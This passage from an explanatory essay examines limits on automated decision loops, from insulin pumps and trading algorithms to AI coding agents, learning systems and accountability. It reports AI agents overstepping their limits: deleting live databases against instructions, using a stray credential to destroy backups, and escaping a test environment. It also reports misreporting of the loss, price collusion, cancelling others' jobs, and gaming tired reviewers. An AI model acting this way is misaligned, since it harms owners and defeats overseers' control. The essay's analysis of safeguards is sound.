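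The user still makes the largest regular decision, which is how much insulin to take for a meal. Injected insulin acts more slowly than food raises glucose, so an algorithm that waits for glucose to rise after a meal responds too late. Before eating, users therefore tell the pump roughly how much carbohydrate the meal contains and confirm the dose. They can also turn off the automation or inject insulin by hand.

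The evidence for this arrangement is stronger than for any other loop discussed here because researchers have tested it in randomized trials. Innolitics' *K243823* (2025), a copy of the US regulator's clearance summary for a newer version of Control-IQ, describes a 13-week trial with 319 adults who had type 2 diabetes. All had glucose sensors, and 215 also used the algorithm. Time in the target glucose range rose by 14 percentage points in the algorithm group and by one point in the control group, a difference of about three hours a day. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with the algorithm and from 8.1% to 7.7% without it.

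The trial recorded one severe episode of low blood sugar, whose cause was unclear. That is reassuring, but the trial covered only about 54 years of use (215 people over 13 weeks), too little to reveal a fault that harms one user in a thousand each year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the algorithm for adults with type 2 diabetes in February 2025, and the trial's researchers expect longer studies, according to Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025).

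Hospitals have since tested the method on their own patients. In a trial reported in June 2026, patients with automated delivery spent 67.7% of the time in the target range, compared with 40.8% for those on several daily injections, according to ADA Meeting News (2026).

Doctors can measure the safe region for blood glucose, but they also have to choose its limits. The usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* uses 63 to 140 for pregnant women, so an insulin loop that keeps most adults within their target could leave a pregnant user outside hers.

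Companies now want to remove the need for users to confirm meals. Insulet is developing a "fully closed-loop" system that needs no action from the user at mealtimes and no initial settings from a doctor. In a trial, 24 people with type 2 diabetes spent 24% more time in the target range with the system than with injections, and the company plans to apply for clearance in 2027, MedTech Dive reports. In another Insulet study, 36 adults spent 64% of the time in range, according to Hospital Management. ConsultantLive's *twiist AID system improves HbA1c, time in range* reports a similar figure, 66%, for 305 adults using Insulet's current product. These results make it plausible that some people with type 2 diabetes could give up the mealtime decision, but they do not show that the two systems work equally well, because the groups differed. People with type 1 have less insulin of their own to make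 up for a late dose.

Several recent insulin pump recalls involved faults that dose limits could not prevent. In 2024, an update to Tandem's iPhone app made the app repeatedly crash and restart, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down. The FDA had counted 224 injuries by mid-April. In 2025, Tandem warned that a faulty speaker could stop some of its pumps from delivering insulin, and reported 59 injuries. Neither fault made a pump exceed its maximum dose. Shutting down is a safe response to low glucose, but someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours if the pump stays off.

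False readings can do more harm. In November 2025, the medical company Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors could give readings that were too low, and said that seven deaths worldwide might be connected with the fault. Such readings can mislead people whether or not they use an automated pump. A loop that receives a falsely low reading will hold back insulin and stay within every limit while the user's actual glucose rises.

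### When agents deleted the data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

Lemkin's ban was only in the agent's instructions, and the agent still had the access to change the live data. Replit responded by separating the database that agents use for development from the one that serves customers. With the databases separated, a careless deletion destroys only test data, even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions.

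In December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a fault in a cloud service, and the agent decided to delete the service's environment and rebuild it. This led to a 13-hour interruption in a tool that customers in part of China use to track their spending, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. Amazon blamed user error, saying that Kiro asks for approval by default but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It said the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool. Even if that is right, nothing outside the agent stopped the deletion. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

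In the third case, in April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete a company's live data and most recent backups. The agent, running in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. When its credentials did not work, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the data and backups at the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the company had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens of that type could also delete storage. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay before such deletions take effect.

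A token restricted to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious. Companies took these ordinary precautions, or should have, long before they used AI agents. Human staff with excessive permissions have deleted databases too. Excessive permissions are more dangerous with an agent because it may try every credential it finds and can finish before anyone has read what it is doing.

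These accounts come mainly from the people and companies involved, who had reasons to blame one another. Nobody has published how many deletions agents carry out correctly, so the cases show which limits were missing but not how often agents fail.

More capable agents have also got past limits that people built to contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a containment failure of its own from the same month.

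### Measuring the danger and having somewhere safe to go

Preset limits have worked better where a machine can measure how close the loop is to causing harm and has a safe action to fall back on. Engineers build fallback controllers to provide that safe action in machines that cannot simply stop.

| Loop | What the limit can measure | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Order router | Money at risk after each trade | Send no more orders |
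| F-16 | Time left before a recovery would fail | Roll level and climb |
| Insulin pump | Glucose and recent doses | Preset background rate, then injections by hand |
| Agent with access to live data | Which data it will change and how much, but not whether the change is wanted | Leave the data alone, if it is still there |

Knight's router met both conditions. The firm could count the money at risk, and it could have stopped sending orders safely, although it would still have held its existing positions. Knight lost $460 million because it had not linked its count of the money at risk to a control that stopped orders. Meeting the two conditions makes a good limit possible, but someone still has to build the limit, place it where every action must pass through it, and test it against a malfunction of the loop itself.

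General-purpose agents meet the first condition only in part. A program can check the name of a database, the number of records a command would delete and the age of the latest backup, but it cannot calculate whether the owner wants the records gone. The same command is routine on a test copy and disastrous on the live database. Ground avoidance in aircraft has a similar problem, because the same descent can end in a landing or a crash. Engineers solved part of that problem by marking runways on a map, and companies can mark their live databases similarly. But ground avoidance has to prevent only one kind of accident, while an agent with email, a browser and a company's passwords can cause many kinds, each of which needs its own measurement.

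Agents often meet the second condition better than aircraft do. Most office work can wait, so an agent that stops before it sends a payment or deletes a file usually does little harm. Stopping is riskier halfway through a task, for example when an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new system, and it is too late once the data is gone. Companies can often create the missing fallback by keeping backups that the agent cannot reach and by holding deleted data for a few days before erasing it. These measures do not help with a leaked customer list or an email that has already arrived.

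A company can therefore narrow an agent's job to bring it closer to the conditions in which preset limits have worked elsewhere. For example, the agent might be allowed to edit only a test copy, spend from a fixed budget and request deletions that take effect after three days. A program can check these limits, and the agent's owner can recover from most of its mistakes. But the limits make the agent less useful to a company that wanted it to repair live systems at night.

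Past tests are weaker evidence for the limits on even a narrow agent than for those on the older machines, because an agent may find a way around them. The 1,670 successful recoveries are good evidence about the F-16 because mountains do not change in response to the system, whereas the PocketOS agent found other credentials when its own failed. Ordinary trial runs can miss this kind of gap, since an agent may have no reason to look for another route until something blocks the usual one. To get comparable evidence, developers would have to block a test copy of the agent on purpose, leave stray credentials within its reach and count how often it uses them.

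## Whether limits hold when loops learn and interact

The preset limits tested in markets, aircraft and insulin pumps mostly applied to loops whose rules stayed the same from day to day. A loop that learns may behave quite differently a year after its limits were set. Loops that interact may also cause harm together that none of them could cause alone.

### Why learning is the hardest stage to bound

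Learning can undermine a company's reason for choosing a limit, even when the limit is still enforced. An engine that blocks orders above $10,000 will keep blocking them whatever the purchasing agent learns. But suppose the company chose $10,000 because it checked 1,000 smaller orders, found one bad one and concluded that orders of that size need no approval. The agent then learns that a new supplier delivers faster and gives it most of the business. Every order stays under the limit, but the company's check is now poor evidence of how many are bad, because few of the 1,000 orders went to that supplier.

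Learning also steers a loop toward whatever its feedback rewards, including exploiting gaps in its limits. A fixed agent may stumble on such a gap once, but an agent that learns will probably return to it if it gained from it the first time.

An agent can change without retraining, for example by keeping notes on what worked or because its developer replaces the underlying model. Each time, the company using it has to decide whether its old evidence covers the new behaviour. The company can try to avoid the problem by restricting what the agent may learn, or test each new version before using it.

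### Pushing each lesson back inside the limits

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, restrict the learning itself. Their loop decides which of seven financial AI agents should handle each task. An evaluator then scores the chosen agent's answer as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the loop updates its preferences:

new preferences = P(old preferences + learning rate × score × direction)

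The direction is the change that would make the loop more likely to choose the same agent for that kind of task. After a right answer the loop moves in that direction, and after a wrong one it moves the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. If a step takes the loop's preferences outside a permitted set, the projection, P, moves them back to the edge of that set. For example, if no agent may receive more than 60% of the tasks and a step would raise one agent's share to 63%, the projection returns it to 60%.

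The loop cannot edit the permitted set. A separate component that never learns draws up the list of candidates for each task, so the loop cannot gradually drop agents from consideration. Whenever the projection corrects a step, the system records the event, then either blocks the loop, slows it down or raises an alert.

The researchers simulated three kinds of work for 250 steps each, with an evaluator that was never wrong. They compared learning with limits, learning without limits, and a fixed ranking. In the table, final concentration is the probability that the loop picks its favourite agent at the end of the run. The average score can range from −1 to 1.

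| Task | Final concentration without limits | Final concentration with limits | Average score with limits | Average score of the fixed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.358 | 0.422 |
| Payments monitoring | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.372 | 0.436 |
| Financial summaries | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.283 | 0.288 |

These figures weakly support the paper's conclusion that only such limits "prevent irreversible concentration of decision authority". In fraud detection, the limits would send about 58 of every 1,000 tasks to agents other than the most-used one, instead of none. Those 58 tasks have some value because they provide continuing data on how the alternatives perform, and the loop could detect if the most-used agent got worse. But a bank that wanted to avoid depending on one agent would hardly be satisfied if that agent still handled 94% of tasks. In the third task the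 limits never took effect, and the loop did not concentrate on one agent even without them.

A stricter limit would presumably have held too, since the projection returns every step to whatever set is permitted. How people choose that set matters most, but the paper does not state its cap on concentration. It does give a minimum exploration probability of 10%. If the loop had made 10% of its choices at random from all seven agents, its concentration could not have exceeded about 0.914, so the rule must have applied to a shorter list of candidates or in some looser way.

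The fixed ranking had the highest average score in all three tasks. In fraud detection, its score corresponds to being right about 71% of the time, compared with 68% for learning with limits. The averages include the early steps, before the loop had learned much, so a longer run might favour learning. But no real loop has an evaluator that is always right. The paper is also unclear about how heavily the fixed ranking relied on one agent. Its table shows low concentration, while its text reports high dominance on another measure. A bank would need to resolve this before deciding that learning was worth the effort of limiting it.

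The record of corrections may be the most useful part of the design, because it shows how much the limits constrain the loop. In payments monitoring, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz report corrections in 18.8% of steps, or about 47 of 250. If each correction alerted a human reviewer, that reviewer would soon develop approval fatigue.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical regulators handle learning one version at a time. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with an AI device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

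The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what may change. A manufacturer might retrain the software on new data to make it more accurate, adapt it to more brands of camera, or tune it for a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. The changes should be few, specific and testable, and the device must keep its intended use.

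For each change, the plan sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the training data and compares the new version with both the previous version and the original. If the new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.

The comparison with the original prevents slow decline. Suppose each update may lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that a device detects. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 85% over ten updates without any version failing a test. Comparing every version with the original limits the total loss to one point.

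One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan for this software lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. Although this is an improvement, it falls outside the plan, which included no way of testing predictions, so the manufacturer cannot advertise it without a new application.

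How the manufacturer makes a change also matters. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer retrains the software for those patients but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

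This approach suits changes that people can foresee and outcomes that they can measure. It is harder to apply to a loop that learns after every action, since nobody can run a clinical test between actions. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on how far those updates can range, which is similar to the projection in *Selection as Power*. A company with a restocking agent could do something simpler: let the agent collect lessons for a month, replay last year's orders with the new version, and release that version only if it did at least as well as the original. The agent would adapt more slowly, but the company would know which version it had tested.

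### When careless approvals become lessons

Both methods depend on someone or something judging results correctly. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that overseeing agents wears people down, describe what could happen if tired reviewers made those judgments. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often assess agents by signals such as how many tasks they complete and how often users object. Tired reviewers object less, and if developers treat the resulting approvals as evidence of good work, training will favour whatever won approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make problems even harder for the next reviewer to notice.

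This can happen without anyone intending it if the agent gets better at getting its actions approved than at choosing actions that should be approved. A developer who used the testers' approvals from Anthropic's experiment as training labels would label most of the dangerous commands as good.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it or show that any developer trains agents on routine permission clicks. A developer could leave those clicks out of training or outweigh them with better evidence. The concern is more serious for a company that lets an agent learn directly from its staff's approvals, because the company may have no other measure of quality.

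The paper suggests checking approvals against independent measures before relying on them. For example, a company could use only the approvals of reviewers who had caught recent planted errors. It could also compare an agent's summaries with the log of its actions, and check whether the summaries become smoother as reviewers tire. These checks would also help when the reviewer is a second AI, since an agent trained to pass its review could learn the reviewer's blind spots in the same way.

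### The flash crash of 2010

Loops can also do harm together even when none has learned anything new or broken a limit. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published a joint report on the events that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. To limit its speed, the company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A volume limit is normally a sensible way for a large seller to avoid swamping a market, because high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

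This time it did not. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In an example with invented figures, volume rises from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute because traders are passing the same contracts around. A 9% limit then lets the program sell 5,400 a minute instead of 1,800, even though there are no new buyers.

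Other firms' safety limits then made matters worse. Many automated traders had limits that paused them when prices moved too far, so that staff could find out why. This was prudent for each firm, but when many firms paused together, they withdrew their offers to buy. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier, some for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

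People still argue about the causes. The exchange where the futures traded disputed the emphasis on the fund, and in 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the fall by placing large deceptive orders. He pleaded guilty the following year. But deception does not explain why a volume limit sped up the selling or why prudent pauses removed buyers from the market. A test of either limit on a single program, in a market that did not react to that program, would have found nothing wrong.

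### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing programs combine both problems because they learn from one another's behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but after hundreds of thousands of rounds they had settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep their members from lowering prices.

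Real markets rarely stay stable for hundreds of thousands of rounds, so the simulation alone does not show that shoppers pay more. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found better evidence at German petrol stations. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only after all of them had adopted it. This is consistent with programs learning to avoid price wars, though the researchers could not see the software.

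In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave pricing agents based on GPT-4 the ordinary goal of maximising long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without long training in pricing. Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect, and prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. A company could therefore raise its prices by rewording an instruction, without meaning to collude.

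Some agents have colluded openly. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending machine business, had persuaded rival agents to coordinate their prices. A rule against discussing prices with competitors could stop this, because a checkpoint can read the messages. It would not stop agents that learn to keep prices high by watching each other, because each price would look like an ordinary business decision and the harm would lie only in how the prices respond to one another.

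### Agents that react alike

Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip, then added one sentence warning that others might follow it. Nearly all the agents took the same road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

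In lending, a shared reaction can exclude a group of applicants. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues consider applicants with short credit histories, whose creditworthiness is harder to estimate. Each lending program is cautious and reduces its estimate according to how uncertain it is:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

Suppose two applicants each have an estimate of 0.60, caution is 0.3, and the program approves scores of at least 0.45. The applicant with a long history has an uncertainty of 0.30 and scores 0.51. The applicant with a short history has an uncertainty of 0.65 and scores about 0.41, so the program refuses them. The program passes its own fairness check, which requires only that applicants with the same score get the same decision.

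The researchers simulated 200 such programs, all reacting to the same reports of losses by becoming more cautious. The two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but the gap between their approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. No program ever failed its check. A limit on the gap itself, enforced by reducing some programs' authority, held it at 5.2 points.

The simulation shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. The researchers programmed caution to rise, so the widening gap was largely built in. Their limit also used exact measurements of the gap, which a real bank would have to estimate from incomplete data. A single program with the same formula would discriminate too, but the shared signal moves all 200 programs in the same direction, so an applicant refused by one has little reason to expect a better result from the next.

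### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents that work for the same owner toward the same goals can also miss a danger that one agent would have caught. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

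Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. For two of the other models, the gap was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

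Much of the difference in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to find that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to about four. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

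Having agents review one another's parts did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. These results bear on the view that a second AI should review each action. The study covers only Anthropic's models, so other developers' agents may need something different.

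Coordination is harder when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios to compare such groups with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. Larger groups often stalled. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in groups of four, compared with 10% in groups of sixteen. Some agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. A cap on total spending would have protected the budget in all these cases, but it would not have helped get the important jobs finished.

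The best remedy depended on the setting. A lead agent helped with the shared budget, but in group food orders and bookings, letting only a lead agent check out worked about as well as trying again. The problem was that agents often placed the order before reading a message with someone's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the check and 45% without it. At a simulated clinic, better instructions were enough to make the separate agents outperform the coordinator. Separate agents therefore need not do worse, but somebody has to find out why a particular group is failing.

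### Who could limit the whole system

A limit on the whole system needs someone who can see the agents' combined effect and has the power to change it. This is easiest for a company that owns all the agents, because it can give them a single budget, put one agent in charge of the finished result and measure outcomes across all of them. For a bank, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose making the chief risk officer or a risk committee responsible for this monitoring, separately from the business units that grant each agent its authority.

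They also propose an early warning that compares the mix of decisions the agents are making with the mix the bank expects. In a simulation, it raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited decisions passed the permitted level, while a monitor that counted only prohibited decisions gave 12 steps' notice. The researchers built the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first. The warning would not detect a harm that left the overall mix unchanged.

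When the agents belong to different owners, the platform where they meet may be able to set the limit. The booking check is one example. Another is the futures exchange's five-second trading halt, which stopped the slide in futures prices on May 6, 2010. But a platform controls only what happens on it. Futures prices began to recover after the halt, while many individual shares, which traded elsewhere, kept falling. Regulators had access to records from across the markets, and they still took nearly five months to publish a full account.

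A public authority usually has to set the limits on pricing programs, because competitors who agreed on how their programs should set prices might be forming the cartel they wanted to prevent. A regulator can restrict what the programs learn from instead of what they charge. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would let RealPage train its models on competitors' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. This would make it harder for the software to coordinate current rents, but it would not stop programs from learning from public prices.

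Any limit on a whole system also restricts loops that have kept to their own limits. In the lending simulation, the control cut the authority of programs that had passed every check. Someone has to decide which loops give way, but in many shared settings nobody has that job. Paliskara and colleagues warn that people cannot count on having a team lead where agents meet by chance. For example, when two families' assistants compete for the same holiday flat, the families have no common manager. Only the booking site could set a rule for both, and it earns its commission whichever family gets the flat.

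## Who answers for a decision no person made

A customer harmed by an AI decision loop may struggle to find anyone who will answer for it, even when the loop has one owner and harmed no one else. Answering for a decision can mean explaining it, correcting it, paying for the harm or accepting blame. These duties can fall on different people, and a company may have to pay for an error that was no particular person's fault.

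### A wrongly frozen account

Suppose a European bank runs a loop that freezes accounts it suspects of fraud. On a Friday evening, a self-employed plumber receives €9,000 for an old van and sends €8,000 to a dealer for a newer one. Thieves also tend to move money to a new recipient soon after it arrives, so the loop gives the payment a fraud score of 0.93 out of 1 and freezes the account. By the time the freeze ends on Monday evening, the plumber's rent payment has failed, and the dealer has sold the van to someone else and kept a €500 deposit.

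Depending on how the bank set up the loop, an analyst may have approved the freeze, or a supervisor may have been watching as the loop acted. The head of fraud wrote the authority limits, which let the loop freeze an account for up to 72 hours if its score was above 0.90. The bank, as the deploying organisation, chose the system and decided how many people would work that weekend. A software company developed the fraud model and trained it on data that included few self-employed people.

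The plumber would normally claim against the bank, because employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. Using software does not change this. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, and in 2024 the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The choice among the four views therefore has little effect on whom the plumber can sue, but more on which employee has to explain the freeze and whether that employee could have prevented it.

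### How each view moves responsibility

Under the strict view, the loop sends the freeze to an analyst for approval, and the analyst approves it after eight seconds. If the request included the plumber's note about selling a van and the analyst ignored it, the analyst is partly at fault. If the request showed only the score, or if it was the 300th that day, the managers who designed the job are mostly responsible.

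With supervision, the freeze takes effect at once and the supervisor answers for failing to lift it. Whether the supervisor is at fault depends on what they could have known. Suppose the plumber phones on Saturday morning to explain. A supervisor who hears about the call and does nothing is clearly at fault. If the call centre never passes the message on, whoever set up the supervision without connecting it to customer complaints is at fault.

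With preset limits, no employee looks at the plumber's account before the freeze, so the person to question is the head of fraud. Suppose the bank's tests had shown that 4% of freezes at this threshold would affect honest customers, and the loop freezes 500 accounts a week. Nobody chose to freeze the plumber's account, but the head of fraud decided to accept about 20 wrongful freezes a week, and had test results and time to think, which the analyst with eight seconds did not. It is reasonable to ask the head of fraud why the threshold was 0.90 and why an honest customer had to wait three days.

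With an automated reviewer, a second model examines the payments and lets the freeze go ahead. Nobody can discipline a model or make it pay damages, so the people who chose and tested it have to answer for its verdict. If different companies supplied the two models, one can argue that the reviewer should have caught the error, and the other that a misleading score caused it. Only the bank could have tested the two models together on its own customers, so if it never did, it would struggle to blame either company.

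### Blame for the nearest person

The main argument against relying on an approver or supervisor comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), which analyses accidents involving complex automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who may have had little control over what the system did takes the blame, which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry).

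According to *Moral crumple zones*, an Observer column about the idea, Elish's cases include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car. The bank's analyst would be in the same position. "An analyst approved the freeze" is true and easy to understand, but it draws attention away from the threshold, the training data and the weekend staffing.

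The person nearest to an accident can still be at fault, however. After the Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had no adequate safeguards against the inattention that automation encourages. The driver and the company can share the fault. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case still fits Elish's argument, since only the driver faced a criminal penalty.

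A company can reduce this problem by giving approvers the information, time and authority to refuse, and by judging them only on what they could have known. But those measures cost money, and a company that skips them can still blame the approver.

### Whether oversight rules give flawed systems cover

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors, so a rule requiring human oversight gives officials a false sense of security. Officials can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check its output, and then "shirk accountability" when it does harm. Such a rule could leave people worse off than if officials had to defend the algorithm on its own merits.

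Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review both claims. A bank does not answer to voters, but its regulator could ask for the same evidence. For the fraud loop, that might mean mixing deliberately wrong test freezes in with the real ones and reporting how many the analysts refused.

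The argument depends on the premise that human oversight fails, but the share of errors people catch varies widely between settings. Removing the human check would not by itself make anyone examine the algorithm more closely. Courts can also disregard a nominal human check, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it treated a credit agency's score as the real decision. But Green's point about a false sense of security applies equally to newer safeguards, such as a policy engine or automated reviewer that a bank buys and never tests.

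### Two conditions for meaningful human control

A different worry is that nobody deserves the blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers and operators cannot predict the machines' behavior well enough to be fairly held responsible for it.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven responded in 2018 with an account of "meaningful human control", a phrase they took from the debate on autonomous weapons. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

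The bank freezes accounts to stop theft, so proof that the plumber had sold a van would have mattered to anyone acting for that reason. If the loop could not take such proof into account, it failed the tracking condition. It also failed the tracing condition if the only person involved was an analyst who did not understand the score. The loop could meet the tracing condition without a person approving each freeze, if the head of fraud understood the model's weaknesses and accepted responsibility for the freezes it would cause.

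By this standard, an approval gate is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. The two conditions can also support different views. A fixed threshold is easy to trace to its author, but it can't account for facts its author left out. A second model that can read the van's bill of sale may track the bank's reasons better, but it is harder to find someone who understands why the model reached its verdict.

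The tracking condition does not settle how to weigh the bank's wish to avoid fraud losses against the plumber's wish to pay the rent. It also sets no minimum for how many relevant facts a system must respond to. The tracing condition answers Matthias fairly well, since a person can understand how often a loop makes mistakes without predicting each one. The answer is weaker if the loop has kept learning since anyone last measured its error rate.

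### What an audit record must contain

None of this can be settled after the fact unless the bank knows what happened. An audit record of the freeze would need at least these entries:

| Item | Entry for the frozen account |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Both payments, the score of 0.93, the model's version, and the customer data it used with the age of that data |
| Limits in force | Version 14 of the fraud policy, signed by the head of fraud: freeze above 0.90, for at most 72 hours |
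| Authority used | The permission under which the loop acted, who granted it and when it expires |
| Action | The freeze, the time it took effect and the banking system's confirmation |
| Override | Who could have stepped in, what they saw and when, and what they did |

An investigator can use the record to narrow down the cause. If the customer data was wrong, the error began before the model ran. If the data was right and the score was unreasonable, the developer has to explain the score. A freeze that lasted 80 hours would suggest that the policy's limit wasn't enforced. If the freeze stayed within the policy, the policy's author may be responsible. The override entry shows whether the plumber's call on Saturday reached someone who could act on it.

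Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature identifies who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. He wants companies to also record what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or presented as the default. This would address the problem in Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts, who mostly followed the agent but seldom mentioned it when explaining their choices. If the analyst's screen showed "freeze" as the preselected answer, the record should include that.

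Companies often assemble such records from scattered logs after something has gone wrong. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a system, Cognitive Core, that writes its record as it works. It divides a decision into steps such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging its own conclusion, and records the output of each. It then decides whether the result can go ahead, perhaps with a later spot check, or must wait for a person. When a person reviews a case, the record shows each stage from assignment to approval, rejection or timeout.

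To reveal tampering, Cognitive Core gives each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the hash before it:

hash of this entry = SHA-256(hash of previous entry + this entry)

If someone at the bank later changes the policy's threshold in Friday's entry from 0.90 to 0.95, the stored hash no longer matches. Someone who can rewrite the whole record could also recalculate every later hash, so the bank should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The method also doesn't detect entries that were false when the system wrote them. A language model's stated reasons need particular caution, because Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can give plausible explanations that leave out what actually swayed their answers.

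Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment, and compared it with two simpler methods that rely on prompts, ReAct and Plan-and-Solve. The paper's summary credits the three systems with 10, 6 and 5 correct decisions, but its case-by-case results show one fewer for each:

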